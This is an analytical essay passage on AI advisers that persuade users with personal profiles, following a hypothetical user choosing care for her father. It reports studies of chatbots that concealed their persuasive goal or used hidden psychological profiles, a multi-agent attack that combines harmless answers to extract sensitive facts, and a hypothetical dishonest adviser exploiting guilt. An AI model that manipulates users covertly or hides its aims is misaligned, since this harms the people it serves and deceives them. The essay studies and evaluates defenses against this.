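A keeper can defend against this by remembering what people have asked. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested attackers that collected harmless answers from several AI agents and combined them into something sensitive. When each agent considered only the current question, two of the three models blocked just 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. When the agents pooled their records of past questions and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90% and still succeeded with 66% to 70% of the harmless requests. Maya's keeper could likewise keep a single count of questions from all advisers and stop answering after a few, since three yes-or-no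 answers can divide people into at most eight groups.

The keeper should also accept questions only from a fixed list. AirGapAgent resists deception partly because the model that reads the profile never receives the outsider's words. A keeper that accepted questions in any wording would lose that protection, because a question could contain a false story designed to change the answer.

### Trusting the keeper

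The keeper has all the information about Maya that a manipulator would want. It has fewer ways to use that information because it can answer only "none", "a little" or "a lot", so it can't nag her, charm her or choose the worst moment to bring up her mother. But it can still give a false verdict. A keeper supplied by the care home might answer "a lot" too often, and an honest adviser would unknowingly pass the exaggeration on to Maya.

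A keeper that starts out trustworthy may not stay so. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary training to make a model more helpful can also make it share private details where they don't belong, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Whoever supplies the keeper would therefore need to retest it after every update, and would owe Maya the same duties as anyone else who held her profile. The keeper's short answers would make some of the testing easier. An auditor could give it invented cases and compare its verdicts with those of people who had read the same facts.

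To work, separation mainly requires that the verdicts given to the persuader reveal little about what would move the person beyond what the persuader could already guess. It also requires a keeper that judges well, limits the questions it answers and belongs to someone with nothing to gain from the person's choice.

Maya's fear that her father will fall comes close to meeting the main condition. A seller would learn hardly anything about her from a verdict that some fear fits, because it would be true of almost anyone who loved a parent with poor balance and steep stairs. A verdict about losing the family house would reveal more, since it depends on how much the house means to her. Her guilt meets the condition only in part. She takes reproaches hard, and the seller would learn from the verdict that she has something to reproach herself with, though not whom she promised or what.

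### Making no emotional appeal

Where separation would reveal too much, the adviser could leave Maya's guilt alone. This protects her from an appeal that goes wrong but can also deprive her of advice she needs. In *Manipulativeness*, the philosopher Marcia Baron follows Aristotle in treating a virtue as a mean between two extremes, and asks what the opposite extreme from manipulativeness is. Her answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes "refraining from offering potentially helpful counsel". She also gives the example of failing to stop someone from driving home drunk.

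An adviser that avoids emotional appeals can still tell Maya most of what she needs to know. It can tell her that her father got up three times last night and that nobody heard him on the stairs. This will probably frighten her, and the facts justify her fear. But the adviser may have to leave out whether it thinks the danger is worth worrying about. An adviser that sticks to facts can also try too hard to influence her, even if it isn't manipulating her, for example by continuing to recite statistics after she has asked it to stop.

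Staying silent about guilt is more harmful, because the facts that would correct it are mostly about Maya herself. If some guilt would fit and nobody mentions it, she may overlook something she owes her mother, though that's unlikely because she is so scrupulous. If her guilt doesn't fit and nobody tells her, she may keep caring for her father until she collapses, or move him and blame herself for years.

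How much an adviser should say therefore depends partly on who the adviser is. A manager who earns a commission on the room has good reason to avoid the subject, and Maya loses little if he does. But if her cousin knows that Maya's mother released her from the promise, and keeps quiet for fear of seeming manipulative, the cousin has the vice that Baron describes as the opposite of manipulativeness.

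## Whether openness and user control protect the person

Maya could let her adviser know about the promise but insist on seeing what it knows about her and how it uses that knowledge. If the adviser wrongly believes that the promise still binds her, she could then correct it, and it should judge her guilt better. If it uses the promise to push her towards an expensive room, she may notice and resist.

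### Manipulation as hidden influence

One definition of manipulation suggests that openness would protect the person. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they mean influence people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they argue that the deepest harm of manipulation is to people's autonomy.

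When Maya knows that someone is trying to influence her, she can take that into account like any other fact. If she knows why the care-home manager keeps bringing up her promise, she can ask what the promise has to do with the room. Otherwise, she may buy the room for his reasons while believing they are her own.

Critics object that people call guilt trips and nagging manipulation even though both are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that their methods make their intentions deniable. This reply fits a manager who poses as a friend of the family. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a teenager who nags for a new phone makes the intention obvious, and nagging does not seem to depend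 on the nagger being able to deny that intention.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum instead deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. If the target can't resist, they count the guilt trip as coercion. If she can resist but gives in, they count it as persuasion by bad reasons, and the decision is still hers. On this view, Janice, who canceled her trip to New York because her father openly guilt-tripped her, made her own choice for a poor reason.

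A defender of the definition could also say that something was hidden from Janice, that her guilt was out of place. But this comes close to Noggle's account, because the problem is now the faulty emotion rather than the secrecy. Telling Janice what her father was doing would not have helped her, since she already knew.

Even if manipulation must be hidden, that does not settle the dilemma, because Premise 3 is about exploiting people, which open pressure can also do. Openness protects Maya from exploitation only if pressure works less well when she can see it, and that needs evidence. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and his coauthors, also calls for evidence, arguing that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so only empirical tests could show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

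### Telling people that a message is tailored to them

In a study by Matz and colleagues, 471 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written for opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. The researchers told one group nothing about the advertisements, a second that AI had written them, and a third that AI had also tailored them to different personalities. People tended to prefer advertisements that matched their own personality on three of the four traits tested, and neither disclosure detectably changed this. But each disclosure applied to both advertisements in a pair, so it could have made people warier of both without changing which one they preferred.

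Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, attached warnings to only some advertisements. In each of three studies, people rated 15 real political advertisements from Facebook. Ten matched how open to new experience the person was, and five of those came with a pop-up warning that the text seemed tailored to appeal to them. The table gives the average persuasiveness ratings, from 1 to 5:

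| Study | Participants | Not tailored | Tailored, no warning | Tailored, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

Carrella and colleagues concluded that the warnings had no meaningful effect. But they treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and tailoring the advertisements added only about 0.15 to 0.22 points. A warning could have removed more than half of the advantage in the first study and still counted as negligible. By their best estimates, the warnings removed about a tenth of the advantage in the first study, a fifth in the second and over a third in the third, though only the last effect was statistically significant. The warnings clearly did not eliminate the advantage, but they may have reduced it a little. The researchers measured how persuasive people found the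 advertisements, not whether anyone's opinion changed.

People can also notice tailoring without being warned about it. Rahman and colleagues asked participants how far the adviser had tailored its case to their situation. The average answer was 5.57 out of 7 when the adviser had used facts about their lives and 3.39 when it had not. Those who heard the personal arguments still changed their rankings more often. Participants who disagreed most with the adviser at the start judged its advice less correct than others did, but they also moved furthest towards it, partly because they had the most room to move. So Maya could doubt her adviser's advice and still follow it.

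However, noticing the personal arguments may still have weakened their effect. These results can't rule that out, because no group received the same arguments in a form they couldn't notice.

Some tailoring is much harder to notice. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) mentions research in which people often overlooked personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's replies unless someone disclosed them. Disclosure made people trust the chatbot less.

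*Sensed but Not Told* tested an even less visible kind of tailoring. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt to it. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

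Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Afterwards, the difference was 0.33 points, which could easily have been due to chance. But the researchers found no clear evidence that the disclosure changed how the measurements affected people's opinions. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position 53% of the time when it had the measurements and 26% of the time when it didn't.

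The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a protective effect. The disclosure always came halfway through, so boredom or practice might also explain the lower ratings. If the pattern is real, though, openness could lower Maya's opinion of an adviser without reducing its influence on her.

### Telling people what the persuader wants

Revealing a chatbot's purpose had a much larger effect in an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent label indicating that AI was involved. A third group saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its goal.

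Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, 13.1 points among those who saw the label and 6.3 points among those who saw the card. People learned little from the label, since at least 98% of each group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Since August 2026, European law has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, but the experiment suggests that this knowledge alone would not protect Maya much.

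The card quoted an order to conceal the chatbot's goal, and that order may have caused much of the suspicion. An honest adviser's card would have no such order to quote. The effect might also wear off as people get used to such cards.

The experiment didn't involve tailoring, but it may explain why noticing the personal arguments didn't protect people in the stock experiment. They could see which ranking the adviser favored, but nobody had told them that the researchers had assigned it. Similarly, Maya might learn more from being told that her assistant earns a commission on the expensive room than from being told that its reply draws on her profile.

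However, resisting persuasion isn't always good for Maya. The chatbot in this experiment was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence, so the card may have led them to discount good arguments as well as bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how much less people changed their views but didn't assess whether they were right to resist. If Maya's father is in danger on the stairs, a notice that makes her distrust every warning could keep her from helping him.

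### Correcting what an assistant believes

Maya can correct a false belief without having to resist anything. If the assistant's profile lists the promise as still binding, she can add that her mother released her from it. An honest assistant should then stop treating guilt about breaking it as fitting.

She has to see a profile before she can correct it. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) suggests asking a chatbot what it remembers, and *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (The Star, 2026) covers ways to ask Gemini and ChatGPT. But a chatbot's answer may leave things out, so a complete list of the stored text would be safer.

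When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, it let users delete individual notes and hold temporary chats that did not use memory. Deleting a note may no longer be enough, because ChatGPT can now also draw on past chats. Maya might delete the note about her promise but leave the conversation where she mentioned it. European data protection law also gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Some services avoid the problem by keeping no memory. The YPS AI Agent, a chatbot for young peacebuilders, keeps nothing after a session ends.

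Maya could also take her records to another service. Most major chatbots let users download their conversations, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, and Claude accepts a summary of another assistant's memory. This makes it easier for her to leave an assistant that misuses her information, because she wouldn't have to explain her life again.

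But users can't easily choose what to bring. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, built a free tool called Selective Memory to demonstrate a solution. It runs on the user's device and searches an exported ChatGPT or Claude file for sensitive subjects such as health and money. The user then decides which conversations to keep and what to black out. Because the tool uses simple keyword and pattern rules, it would probably flag Maya's overdraft but might miss a promise described in ordinary family language. It also takes some technical skill to install.

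Moving a profile creates its own risks. The file on Maya's device records everything she told the assistant, and anyone who gets hold of the device could read it. The old company may also keep its copy unless she has it deleted.

Even with good controls, Maya may make the profile less accurate when she corrects it. Because she blames herself easily, she might replace "cared for her father for six years" with "never did enough for him". The assistant could guard against this by keeping a record of what happened separate from her opinion of it, and by showing her the evidence before she changes an entry.

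A more accurate profile can also help a manipulator, because badly matched appeals can do worse than generic ones, as they did in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*. If Maya corrected a dishonest assistant's mistaken idea of what she cares about, it could match its appeals to her better. Whether a correction protects her therefore depends on which fact it records. Recording that her mother released her removes a reason to reproach her, but if the profile shows how much the family house means to her, a persuader has something to threaten.

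### Dashboards that show a model's picture of its user

Stored memories do not include everything a model infers about someone during a conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes an early attempt to show users these inferences. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2 model to read its estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the chat displayed the estimates and updated them as the conversation went on. Users could change an estimate and see how the chatbot's answer changed.

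Some of the changes were hard to justify. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

In a trial with 19 people, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six turns of conversation. One man found that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses because it took him for a woman. Participants valued being able to correct such mistakes, which is some evidence that openness helps people fix a chatbot's false beliefs about them. But it is much easier to check whether a chatbot has your gender right than whether it has understood a promise. The trial also did not measure whether corrections led to better advice.

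The trial did not test whether the dashboard helped people resist persuasion, and participants' comments give mixed evidence. Some trusted the chatbot less after finding that it stereotyped them. But ten participants linked their trust to the accuracy of its picture of them, and people reported trusting it more when that picture was right. A dishonest adviser who knew Maya well might therefore win her trust by showing her what it knew.

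### Challenging the tailoring before it persuades

Rahman and colleagues argue that people need to be able to challenge personalisation before a system uses it to argue for something. They propose that an adviser should show which outcome it is promoting, whose aims that outcome serves, which personal facts it used and how those facts changed its argument. Users could remove or revise the facts, and see the personalised argument next to an unpersonalised version. The researchers have not tested these proposals.

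Suppose Maya's assistant recommends the expensive room. The version written without her profile gives the price, size and view. The personalised version adds only a reminder that she promised her mother she would look after her father. By comparing them, Maya can see that the reminder adds no information about the room. She should read the version without her profile first, because she can't easily set aside the reminder once it has upset her.

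This comparison would help less when she asks whether she should feel guilty about moving her father at all, because the plain version would leave out the promise, which is relevant to that question. The personalised version could also mislead her by leaving out what she said in support of the other side.

Comparing Maya's conversations with other people's could reveal a pattern that hers alone would not. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people chatted with a chatbot called Day for a month. The researchers then showed them excerpts from other participants' conversations before revealing the hidden psychological profiles that Day had used. Maya might learn from such excerpts that her assistant brings up family promises mainly with people who hesitate over a price. She would need to learn this before she signed a contract.

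Rahman and colleagues also suggest asking people beforehand what evidence would justify changing their minds. This could help Maya notice when she is being swayed by something other than that evidence, but her answer would be very useful to a manipulator. The researchers warn that knowing a person's starting position can help a system persuade her. Maya could avoid this by writing her answer on paper, where the assistant would not read it. She could note in the morning that she would pay extra for a room near the nurses but not for a view, then check the note before replying to the manager that night.
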